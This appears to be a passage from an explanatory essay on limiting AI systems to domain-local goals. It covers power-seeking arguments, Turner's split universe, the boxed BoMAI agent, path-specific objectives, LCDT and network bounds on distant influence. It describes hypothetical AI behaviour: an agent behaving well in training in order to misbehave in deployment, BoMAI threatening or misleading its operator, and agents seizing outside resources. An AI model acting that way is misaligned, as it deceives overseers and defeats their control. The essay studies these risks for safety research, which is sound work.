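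Thorstad also suggests several remedies. The agent could follow moral rules that limit what it may do in pursuit of its goal, or it could multiply each act's utility by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic. Either might restrain the agent, but would make its choices depend on what happens outside, so its goal would no longer be domain-local. Another suggestion is to put an upper bound on utility, but that isn't enough by itself. In the example above, utility can't go higher than 4, and the agent burns every outside bit to get there.

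Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, desires picked at random are as likely to favor one act as the other, and Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. There is a bias toward acts that leave more choices open later, but those acts need not involve resources, and more options take longer to think through. An agent with random desires might also dislike stealing. An agent that cares only about its domain can't dislike a theft outside it, so its choice depends on whether the theft serves its goals inside the domain.

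*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea without relying on regions or bits. An agent's present position gives it a range of ways to spread probability over the possible outcomes. If another position would extend this range in every direction, the agent will prefer that position unless it values all outcomes equally, because there it could take its best present option and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's options in this way.

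This result doesn't apply to most real choices, which open some options and close others. Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping a friend suggested, each of them has complete power over the topping. Burned bits are different because nobody can use them again.

### When the domain already has enough

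Tarsney notes that an agent may have no incentive to seek even near-absolute power if its prospects are already very good without it. Suppose the agent in the Bit Universe starts with four units of energy. It can then flip all four home bits and score 4 without touching the outside. No plan can score higher, so leaving the outside alone is now optimal, and Theorem 2 no longer applies because the condition *U*(*b*) > *u* fails.

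Theorem 1 still applies, though. A plan that flips the home bits and also burns the outside ones scores 4 too, so the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify how their agent chooses between equally good plans. The agent would prefer the harmless plan if reaching the outside made the home region even slightly worse, for instance by using up energy it needed for the home bits.

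Uncertainty can again give the agent a reason to use the outside region, as it did for the enchanted broom that could never be sure its cauldron was full. Suppose the agent has a 99.9 percent chance of success using only what it has at home, and a 99.99 percent chance with outside help. A full maximizer will seek that help as long as doing so carries less than about a 0.09 percent risk of ruining everything. By contrast, an agent that could double its score from 2 to 4 with outside help would accept any risk below one half.

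A designer could instead let the agent stop at 99.9 percent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be safe, as does Yudkowsky, because the agent could reach the target by building a second, more powerful agent that doesn't stop there.

The amount of resources an agent needs also depends on how long its goal lasts. A program that has to keep one greenhouse warm until tonight may need only the gas already in its tank. If it has to keep the greenhouse warm for thirty years, it will have a reason to get fuel and spare parts from elsewhere unless the greenhouse already contains a thirty-year supply.

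## Three ways to close the routes across a boundary

To give a domain-local goal a structural guarantee, a designer has to break every causal path from the agent's decision to something outside the domain and back in. The designer could put the agent somewhere with no route to the rest of the world, seal it in a room until its reward is final, or leave the routes open and have the agent's objective ignore them.

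### A universe in two halves

In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines a universe that splits in two. Humans in the left half write a utility function for a powerful AI, which then runs in the right half. From then on, neither half can affect the other. Turner doesn't offer this as a plan and grants that getting the AI across would take magic.

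Turner assumes that the utility of a whole history is the sum of the utilities of its halves:

*U* = *U*(left) + *U*(right)

If the AI follows causal decision theory, the left half has the same expected utility, *k*, whatever the AI does. An action's expected utility is therefore *k* plus its expected utility in the right half, and *k* cancels when the AI compares two actions. So the AI has no reason to kill the humans or seek power over them.

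This holds even if the AI's utility function covers both halves and the AI cares a great deal about the left one. The guarantee comes entirely from the missing arrows, so confining the AI's goal to the right half would not strengthen it.

A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI alone in its half may still want to preserve itself, improve its thinking and gather resources. Turner claims only that none of this threatens anybody, because no humans live there. The danger from power-seeking depends on the AI's surroundings as well as its goal.

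Most of the alignment problem remains after the split. Optimizing hard for a measure of what people want tends to make the measure inaccurate, so an AI with an incomplete goal will still produce a poor result. Human values are still hard to write down, and an AI that learns by trial and error may still end up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. But most such mistakes would leave only the right half worthless to the humans, who would keep their lives and their own half.

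One commenter objected that anyone can lower the stakes of a problem by not caring how it turns out. Losing the right half is indeed a disaster if the humans value it highly, but an AI that can also kill them puts more at risk.

A more important objection for anyone who hopes to use such an AI is that the humans can't watch it and correct it, because any signal that reached them would let the AI affect them. They therefore have to get its code right the first time. They also can't collect anything it makes, such as tomatoes from a greenhouse in the right half.

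Turner assumes causal decision theory because an AI that reasoned differently might make threats across the gap. It could commit to making the right half as bad as possible by human standards, perhaps by simulating people and torturing them, unless the left half turned out as the AI wished. Humans who predicted this might give in, even though no signal crossed the gap. A goal confined to the right half would help here, because the AI would then gain nothing from what the humans did in the left half.

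Real distances mostly delay and weaken effects without stopping them, so a designer who wants this kind of guarantee has to build a barrier.

### A sealed room with a door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a barrier that has to hold for only one episode at a time. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer with no network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize its reward in the current episode.

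The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first ends the episode by giving every remaining step a reward of 0, and then the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever.

The arrows that matter are:

action → room → reward in this episode

room → operator leaves → outside world → room in the next episode → later rewards

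Over many episodes, effects cross the boundary in both directions. But BoMAI's actions can't affect the outside world until after the episode's last reward, and later rewards don't count toward the utility of those actions. No path therefore runs from an action through the outside world to a reward that counts, so by the path test, BoMAI has no control incentive on anything outside the room, including its operator's bank account and next year's elections.

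The seal on the room has to stop every kind of signal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) propose a design for such a room in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, and they think a nation or a large company could afford it.

The operator is inside the room, so BoMAI has plenty of reason to influence the operator. It gains by giving convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. It might even threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside, it would have no reason to hold back. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act on the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This is a fair answer to an open threat, but it doesn't cover an operator who trusts a faulty answer and acts on it. BoMAI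 has no reason to cause or prevent the resulting harm.

### What BoMAI has to believe

BoMAI has to learn how the world works, so it will leave the outside world alone only if its learned model, like the designer's diagram, contains no route across the boundary.

Cohen and colleagues worry in particular that BoMAI might form a false belief about its reward. The operator's reward is stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever number the memory holds in the end. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored number. Under this belief, the reward depends on later events outside the room, which extends BoMAI's horizon just as the five o'clock ledger entry moved the greenhouse program's horizon from one o'clock to five. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits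 this belief as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't by itself make an agent behave well.

Their remedy is to make BoMAI favor, from the start, models that use little memory during an episode. BoMAI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards, and it plans with the most probable one. Each program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only *ℓ* cells of memory during an episode. Its starting probability is proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, ten extra cells make a program's starting probability ten billion times smaller. A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterward, so BoMAI favors models in which nothing outside can affect the present reward.

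Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

- BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its own behavior as accurately as anyone could ask.
- With a small enough β, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that need more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
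- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than that.

A model that wasn't benign would therefore have to be both above the memory limit and below it.

The last step is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They reason that tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. As preliminary evidence, their 2021 paper compares ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard by the smallest neural network that did well at each. The widest layer of that network had 20 units for a task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables each. The fourfold gap between the two larger tasks suggests that network width reflects difficulty as well as size. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would compare one environment with a larger one that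 contains it, but they found no such data.

A companion result shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some early episodes and progressively fewer later ones. Neither result gives a time by which it holds. BoMAI could be dangerous at first, although its designers expect it to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there. That seems likely, since a mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door in an afternoon. Nobody can run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

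### Removing the seal or the ending

Suppose the room has an internet connection but the episode still ends on time. In the first hour of an eight-hour episode, BoMAI could hire someone to bribe the operator, and collect the extra reward for the other seven:

action → outside world → operator → reward

The greenhouse program with a one-hour horizon, which had a reason to email the gas supplier, is in this position. The 2021 paper gives a more drastic example, a version of BoMAI that scores well when its messages help the operator predict events correctly. Cohen and colleagues warn that without the box, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

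Now suppose the seal is perfect until the door opens, but the episode continues afterward. Say an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.6 at each, for a total of 6. After the fourth step, BoMAI persuades the operator to go out on an errand that will rig the reward. It earns nothing at steps 5 and 6, while the room is empty, and then the full reward of 1 at each of the last four steps. Its total is

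4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 6.4,

so the errand is worthwhile. Under BoMAI's actual rule, sending the operator out after the fourth step would leave it with 2.4.

A machine that only answers questions can be in the same position. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that its answers affect the world through the people who act on them. If the machine is trying to be as accurate as possible over the long run, a good strategy may be to give answers that make the world more predictable, because its later answers would then score better.

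BoMAI therefore needs both the seal and the time limit. The seal removes its reasons to control the outside during the episode, and the end of the episode removes its reasons to control anything later. If a sealed agent's goal had no end date, the door would have to stay shut forever, and the agent would be as useless to its owners as the AI in the other half of the universe. BoMAI's operator can go home every evening because its goal ends with the episode.

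### Scoring actions as if the outside kept its default values

A greenhouse needs gas, electricity and an owner, so a designer may have to leave its routes open. The designer can instead change how the agent scores its actions, using the *path-specific objectives* that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) presents an earlier version of the idea, which formalizes a suggestion by the researcher Chris Olah. In its example, an AI maximizes its reward but ignores any effect it has through the program that calculates the reward, so it has no incentive to rewrite that program.

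Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A user's preferences are an example. A designer who wanted to give a domain-local goal a guarantee could treat every variable outside the domain in the same way.

Let *Z* stand for the variables the agent should not use, and let *ā* be some harmless default action. The agent scores an action *a* by

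*U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*),

which is the utility it would get if it took action *a* while *Z* took the value it would have had under *ā*. Whatever the action does inside the domain counts in full. Whatever it does to *Z* counts for nothing.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is slow and earns 1, while the short path would earn 10 but is blocked by a person standing beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, with the person's present position as the default, scores every plan as if the person would stay on the path. Pushing then gains nothing and the short path still counts as blocked, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

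If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the default outcome now has the person in the river. In one test, where a tenth of the agent's actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path, and its average reward was 1.43. The method stops the agent from planning to use the person but lets it take advantage of what has already happened.

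The proof uses the path test. Maximizing this score is equivalent to maximizing ordinary utility in an edited diagram with no arrows into *Z* from the agent's actions or from the rest of the domain. Both sets of arrows must be removed, because if only the arrows from its actions were removed, the greenhouse program could still affect the neighbor's temper through its lamps. With both sets removed, no path leads from the decision to *Z*, so the agent has no control incentive on *Z*.

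The default must not depend on what the agent does, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting it by simulating what *Z* would do under a trusted policy, using a rule for how *Z* normally changes, or freezing *Z* at its present value.

### LCDT and other people's decisions

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, makes a similar edit to how an agent models other agents' decisions. The L stands for "lonely". When an LCDT agent chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It replaces that link with what it would have expected the other agent to do anyway. It can still learn how other agents respond to it, but it disregards that knowledge when it chooses.

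LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in real use. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving in real use earns 4. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory has some reason to behave well now for a chance to earn 4 later. An LCDT agent doesn't think its behavior can affect the overseer, so it has no reason to pretend. It misbehaves in training, where the developers can see the misbehavior and correct it.

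LCDT has large gaps as a way to protect everything outside a domain. It leaves open any route without an agent on it, so a greenhouse program could still have a reason to cut down an empty forest for fuel. In the comments, Joe Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent could also swap the wiring of two buttons before someone pressed one. Its model would show no effect on the person's choice, but the agent would still control the result. And if the model describes a person neuron by neuron, it may contain nothing that the agent classifies as a decision, in which case LCDT cuts no causal links.

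LCDT also makes an agent much less capable. An LCDT agent can't usefully ask someone to open a door, because it assumes asking makes no difference. If a person decides its reward, all its actions look equally good to it.

Collman mainly objected that such an agent reasons badly about the people around it. Suppose it is thinking of burning a man's kite, which it expected him to be flying this afternoon. It isn't allowed to revise that expectation because of its own choice, so it can predict both that the kite is almost certainly ash and that the man is probably still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the confusion arises only at the moment of choice and doesn't spoil what the agent learns. But such predictions are a poor basis for choosing actions when people are involved.

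Collman added that the agent would accept any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its later self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger answered that LCDT is supposed to make an agent honest, not good, and that developers would catch such behavior in training.

Hubinger would use LCDT mainly for an agent that imitates a trusted process, such as a person who answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves. Such an agent tries to match a prediction and doesn't need to influence anybody. Collman replied that an accurate simulation of people would itself contain agents, so the LCDT agent would misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger agreed this was a real concern.

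### What it costs to ignore a route

The reservoir agent shows what happens when an objective ignores people's reactions. It could keep angry residents from turning the council against it either by releasing water or by running a dishonest campaign. Suppose the designer now excludes the residents' anger from the agent's objective and sets its default to what it would be if the river kept flowing, so that they are calm:

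| Action | Water left, on average | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the gates, do nothing else | 80 | 100 |
| Release water for the town | 90 | 90 |
| Shut the gates, run the campaign | 98 | 98 |

An ordinary agent runs the campaign. The path-specific agent shuts the gates and tells no lies, because it sees no benefit in changing how anyone feels. It also sees no benefit in giving the town water, since the residents' power over the gates no longer gives it any reason to treat them well. The town runs dry, the council steps in half the time, and the agent ends up with less water than if it had been generous. A different default for the residents' anger would change all three scores by the same amount, so the agent would make the same choice.

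The method also needs a correct causal model. The designer has to choose the variables, draw the arrows and specify which variables the agent may not use. A designer who excluded the gas supplier but forgot the firm that delivers the gas would leave the route through that firm open. Experiments also can't supply every quantity the model needs. For example, no experiment can show how many tomatoes would grow over several steps if the program bribed the supplier but the gas price behaved as if it hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for single-step effects, these quantities generally have to come from a simulation or further assumptions.

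They tried the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. When the objective excluded the users' preferences, they drifted less, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Training took less than 15 percent longer. But the preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

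Side effects can also be systematic. If an excluded variable is statistically related to the agent's utility, the agent may consistently shift it in one direction without any incentive to do so. For example, the article that a user finds most interesting may also be the one that radicalizes them. A system that optimizes only for clicks will keep showing such articles, even if its objective doesn't reward changing the user's views. Armstrong and Gorman criticize the removal of control incentives for this reason in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the point.

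The method is therefore safe only where the excluded variables are stable. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be a reasonable assumption for something that can be isolated, such as the program that calculates a reward. For a domain-local goal, everything outside the domain would have to be stable, including the town's drinking water.

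## How distance, speed and horizon together limit outside influence

A designer who can neither seal the greenhouse nor make the program ignore its surroundings may still get some protection from distance, because effects take time to travel. If the program's goal has a deadline, influencing a distant place helps achieve the goal only if the program's influence can reach that place and then affect the greenhouse before the deadline. The deadline therefore limits how far away the program has reason to act, and that distance depends on how fast effects travel.

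### Out and back at the speed of light

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second. Suppose the program acts now, its horizon is *T* seconds away, and some place is *d* kilometers away. Light needs 2*d*/*c* seconds for the round trip, where *c* is its speed, so the place can serve as a mediator only if

*d* ≤ *cT*/2.

The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometers away over the surface, and light could travel that distance and back in about 0.13 seconds. In one hour, light could make a round trip to anything within about 540 million kilometers, or 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Mars is always within this radius and Jupiter is always outside it. A designer would need a horizon of a fraction of a second to put even one town on Earth out of reach by physics alone, which is too short to open a greenhouse vent.

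Jupiter can still affect the greenhouse within the hour, because its light takes at most about 54 minutes to arrive. The program might have reason to watch for a radio burst from Jupiter, but it couldn't cause or prevent one in time to benefit.

Many useful things travel much more slowly than electronic signals. If a truck has to drive out at 80 kilometers an hour, pick up gas and return within the hour, the supplier can be at most 40 kilometers away. If the program orders by email, the truck only has to make one trip, and the radius doubles to 80 kilometers. If the program needs a payment or a password instead of gas, both the request and the delivery are electronic, and the other party can be anywhere on Earth. The designer therefore has to calculate the radius from the fastest channel available in each direction.

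### Networks with a speed limit

Engineers who control large networks have calculated the effect of this kind of delay. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) asked how much a controller loses by ignoring everything beyond its own neighborhood.

In their model, every node of a network has a state and takes an action at each step. A node might be a stretch of road with its queue of cars and its signals, or a person in an epidemic who is either infected or healthy. A node's next state depends only on its own action and on the present states of itself and its direct neighbors:

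P(*s*(*t*+1) | *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) = Πᵢ Pᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) | *s*_Nᵢ(*t*), *a*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *N*ᵢ is node *i* and its neighbors, and the product means the nodes' next states are independent given the present. Each node follows a fixed policy that depends only on its own state. Its reward, which lies between 0 and *r̄*, depends only on its own state and action, so the reward is a domain-local goal with the node as its domain. Influence moves at most one link per step.

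Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted sum of node *i*'s rewards when the network starts with states *s* and actions *a*. The *exponential decay property* holds if there are constants *c* and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that

|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)| ≤ *c*ρ^(κ+1)

for every distance κ and any two starting situations that agree at all nodes within κ links of *i*. Changing everything farther away then changes node *i*'s value by an amount whose upper limit shrinks by the same factor with every extra link.

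Qu and colleagues prove that discounting is enough to guarantee this property, however strongly neighbors affect each other. With discount factor γ, the effect of everything more than κ links away is at most

*r̄*γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

The proof compares two runs of the network that start alike within κ links of node *i* and differently beyond:

- Influence covers one link per step, so node *i*'s state and action at step *t* depend only on how the network started within *t* links. Up to step κ, they have the same probabilities in both runs, and the expected rewards are equal.
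- From step κ + 1 onward, the distant differences may have arrived. At worst, the node earns *r̄* at every later step in one run and 0 in the other.
- Discounting multiplies the difference at step *t* by γᵗ. The total is therefore at most *r̄*(γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …), which equals *r̄*γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, everything more than 50 links away can change the node's value by at most about 0.05, out of a maximum of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 60 out of 100. Getting the same proportional protection would then require a distance of 534 links instead of 50.

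A hard horizon can reduce distant influence to exactly zero. Steps are numbered from 0, and *h* is the last step whose reward counts. The two runs have the same expected rewards through step κ, so if *h* is no greater than κ, nothing more than κ links away can affect the goal, however large the rewards are. If *h* is greater than κ, expected rewards can differ in only *h* − κ of the steps that count, so without discounting the effect is at most *r̄*(*h* − κ).

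### From dependence to incentives

These results bound how much a node depends on distant places while every node follows a fixed local policy, but they don't yet show how much an agent could gain by controlling those places.

Suppose an agent that cares only about node *i* could permanently take over every node more than κ links away without giving up any reward. The proof's counting argument still applies, because nothing that happens at those nodes can affect node *i* before step κ + 1. The takeover would therefore be worth at most *r̄*γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ) to the agent.

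An agent that can act only at node *i* has less to gain, because its influence first has to travel outward. Its action at step 0 changes its own state at step 1 and can reach a node *d* links away no earlier than step *d* + 1. The effect needs another *d* steps to return, so it reaches node *i* no earlier than step 2*d* + 1. For nodes more than κ links away, *d* is at least κ + 1, so the action's effect through them cannot change the agent's reward before step 2κ + 3.

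In the test for a control incentive, giving all those distant nodes the histories they would have had under a different decision therefore changes no expected reward before step 2κ + 3. The agent's expected utility changes by at most

*r̄*γ^(2κ+3)/(1 − γ).

With a hard horizon, a node *d* links away can carry a control incentive only if 2*d* + 1 is no greater than *h*. For everything more than 50 links away, with rewards of at most 1, the limits are:

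| Time limit on the goal | Largest possible value | Most the agent's value can depend on distant nodes | Most it can gain by using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, no cut-off | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| γ = 0.99, no cut-off | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Last step 50, no discount | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Last step 100, no discount | 101 | 50 | 0 |
| None | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

When the last step is 100, nodes between 50 and 100 links away are in the same position as Jupiter. They can affect the agent's reward in time, but the agent can't influence them in time to benefit.

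Qu and colleagues built a test network in which a reward depends on distant nodes without creating an incentive to control them. Eight nodes form a line, and only node 1 earns a reward. Node 1 copies the state of node 2. Each of nodes 2 to 7 can reach the good state only with the right action, and is more likely to reach it if the next node along is already there. Node 1's reward therefore depends on actions all the way down the line. But influence runs only toward node 1, so an agent that acts only at node 1 has no control incentive on any other node.

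A single program that ran all eight nodes to maximize node 1's reward would gain something from getting every action right, but very little from the actions at the far end. If node 8 always took the wrong action and the others the right ones, each node from 7 down to 2 would have a four in five chance of making up for a bad neighbor, so node 1 would lose its reward at only about 6 steps in 100,000. With the γ of 0.7 that Qu and colleagues used, this lowers node 1's discounted reward by about 0.00001 out of a possible 3.3. The general formula allows a loss of up to 0.27 because it covers the worst case, in which every link passes on the whole effect.

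Even within reach, many variables can't serve as mediators. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) find the relevant ones by working backward from the reward. They start with the variables that affect a node's reward directly, add the neighboring variables that affect those one step earlier, and continue for κ links. This process would keep a gas supplier's price but not the color of the supplier's van. Also ignoring the other state variables within reach at most doubles the limit on the error.

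Even when the agent can gain only a little, it could do great harm to others. It might ruin a distant town to gain 0.0002, unless it would lose more than that by reaching the town.

### Shortcuts

Distance in these results means the number of links, not kilometers. Once the greenhouse program has an internet connection, its bank, its gas supplier and a stranger on another continent may all be one or two links away.

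Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, study networks in which long links appear at random. Let *X* be the number of steps before anything from more than κ links away first affects node *i*'s reward. With rewards of at most 1, the effect of those distant nodes is at most

E[γ^*X*]/(1 − γ).

If only neighbors can affect each other, *X* is at least κ + 1 and the earlier formula applies. Even rare shortcuts loosen the limit considerably. In the earlier example, γ = 0.9 and κ = 50. If there is also a 1 percent chance at each step that some distant node connects directly to node *i*, influence has about a 39 percent chance of arriving within 50 steps, and the limit rises from about 0.05 to about 0.85.

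Some networks with long links still offer good protection. If the chance of a link falls exponentially with its length, and the number of nodes at each distance grows no faster than a power of that distance, the limit shrinks almost exponentially. But in social networks, a person can have a cousin in Australia without having hundreds of acquaintances in between. In small-world models, which are common models of these networks, the chance of a link falls only as a power of its length. Lin and colleagues point out that their limit then shrinks no faster than a power of κ.

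In this model, links come and go by chance, with probabilities that nobody's actions can change. But a capable agent could add links by opening an account, hiring a courier or asking its owner for a faster connection. The designer would therefore have to measure distance in the best network the agent could build before its horizon.

### Policies that respond to distant events

People can carry influence over long distances without new equipment. Suppose the gas supplier reads about a pipeline failure on another continent and raises its price at once. The failure then affects the greenhouse long before a gas shortage could reach it.

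Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, work out what happens when every node's policy can see κ_π links away. In one step, influence moves one link through the network and up to κ_π more through the next round of actions. If two runs start alike within κ links of a node, the node's rewards are sure to agree only for the first

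⌈κ/(κ_π + 1)⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this number *m*. The later rewards can change the node's value by at most 2*r̄*γ^*m*/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is there because rewards in this model can be as low as −*r̄*.

With κ = 50, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a node's value can vary over a range of 20. If each policy uses information only from its own node, the rewards agree for 50 steps, and distant differences can change the value by at most about 0.1. If each policy uses information from up to four links away, the rewards agree for only 10 steps, and the limit rises to about 7. Distant differences would still have no effect on a goal that counted only the first ten rewards. If every node's policy could use information from the whole network, even a very short horizon would exclude almost no distant influence.

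The strength of a policy's reaction matters as well as how far it can see. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-node example from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn at once. The second node's next state copies the first node's action. If the first node's action barely depends on its own state, a change in that state hardly affects the second node, but if the action depends entirely on the state, the whole change reaches the second node.

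This weakens the case for relying on distance to contain a highly capable agent. Skilled agents often succeed by responding closely to their circumstances, and so do the traders and officials they deal with. Networks of such agents may therefore pass on distant effects more fully than a network of simple traffic signals would.

### Goals with no time limit

With no discount and no cut-off, distance only delays an effect. The long-run average reward per step is one way to express an open-ended goal, and under it a lasting improvement counts in full however late it arrives.

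Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* that exponential decay can't hold in general for such goals. In one example, each node picks a color and earns 1 when none of its neighbors has the same color. An average reward of 1 is possible only if the whole network can be colored so that no neighbors match. With three or more colors, no known method can quickly decide this for every large network. A simpler case suggests why distance doesn't help. On a line of nodes with only two colors, the color at one end determines the color at the other, however long the line is.

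Decay does hold if the nodes affect each other weakly enough. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the most that a change in node *j*'s present state can alter the probabilities of node *i*'s next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a node's effect on itself, *C*ᵢᵢ, changes in its action count too. The theorem in the 2020 paper requires that, for every node *i*,

Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1.

The effect of everything more than κ links away is then at most *r̄*ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − ρ), which is the earlier formula with ρ in place of γ. The bound shrinks with distance because effects weaken as they travel, even though they count in full when they arrive, whereas discounting gives less weight to distant effects that can arrive at full strength.

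To prove this, Qu and colleagues again compare two runs, and give each node an upper bound on how much it can differ between them. The bound starts at 0 for nodes within κ links of node *i* and at 1 for nodes farther away. At each step, a node's new bound is a weighted sum of the old bounds for itself and its neighbors, with the *C*ᵢⱼ as weights. Node *i*'s bound stays at 0 up to step κ, because the differences haven't reached it yet. Each node's weights add up to at most ρ, so after *t* steps no bound can exceed ρᵗ. Adding up ρᵗ from step κ + 1 onward gives the formula.

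Suppose each node's weights are 0.4 for itself and 0.25 for each of two neighbors. Then ρ is 0.9, and the limit at 50 links is again about 0.05. If the weight for each neighbor rises to 0.3, the sum reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any limit. Weak interaction also strengthens the protection from discounting, because the two factors multiply. At 50 links, the limit is about 60 with γ = 0.99 alone, and including ρ = 0.9 lowers it to about 0.03.

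The condition is hard to meet for an agent with real control over its own domain. If the heater reliably determines whether the greenhouse is warm or cold at the next step, *C*ᵢᵢ is 1, so the condition fails even without counting any neighbors.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a weaker condition that accounts for how strongly the policies in use react. They put the strengths of influence between nodes into a matrix and require its largest eigenvalue, which governs how influence grows or fades over many steps, to be below 1. In one example, each of two nodes affects itself with strength 0.6, and the first also affects the second with strength 0.6. The strengths acting on the second node sum to 1.2, so the sum test fails. But the second node has no effect on the first, so influence can't build up by going back and forth. The largest eigenvalue is 0.6, so distant effects fade. This guarantee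 covers only a specified set of policies, so it can fail if the agent persuades its neighbors to behave differently.

Some form of weak interaction still has to be assumed separately. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) continues to base exponential decay on the 2020 condition. A designer whose program has a near cut-off needs to know only how fast effects can travel. For an open-ended goal, the designer also needs to know how much of an effect survives each link. People build pipelines, contracts and payment systems so that almost nothing is lost along the way.

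## What training rewards under each limit

Developers of most modern AI systems can't write in a goal directly. They choose a reward, and training adjusts the system's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it more often does what earns reward. Developers who want a limited goal can therefore only limit the reward and hope the system learns a goal with the same limit.

### The incentivized episode

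Suppose that each day at noon the greenhouse program either emails its gas supplier to haggle or doesn't. It currently sends the email with probability *p*. At six o'clock, the developers calculate the day's reward and update the program with REINFORCE, a standard training method. The update changes the log-odds of sending the email, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which go up and down with *p*. After a day with an email, they rise by (1 − *p*) times the reward. After a day without one, they fall by *p* times the reward. (A small constant, the learning rate, scales both changes.) If the average reward is *R*₁ with the email and *R*₀ without it, the average change is

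*p*(1 − *p*)*R*₁ − (1 − *p*)*pR*₀ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

Training therefore pushes the program toward sending the email only if the email raises the number that the developers calculate at six. If haggling lowers the price of gas only from tomorrow, *R*₁ equals *R*₀ and the average push is zero. If the developers waited until tomorrow evening and counted tomorrow's fruit as well, the push would be positive.

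Carlsmith uses the term *incentivized episode* for the period after an action during which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. An update can't depend on anything that happens after it, so if training runs from January 1 to July 1, no incentivized episode can be longer than six months, and most are much shorter.

Developers also use the word "episode" for any convenient unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* and warns that the incentivized episode may be longer. For example, a language model predicts text one token at a time, but its training rewards internal computation that helps with later tokens. Anyone who called each prediction an episode would wrongly conclude that training never encourages the model to prepare for later ones.

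### Rewards for using the outside

Suppose the reward is the weight of fruit grown in this one greenhouse during the day. The noon email gets the program extra gas by two o'clock, which raises the day's growth from 10 grams to 12. When the probability *p* of sending the email is 0.1, the log-odds of sending it rise by an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18, before scaling by the learning rate.

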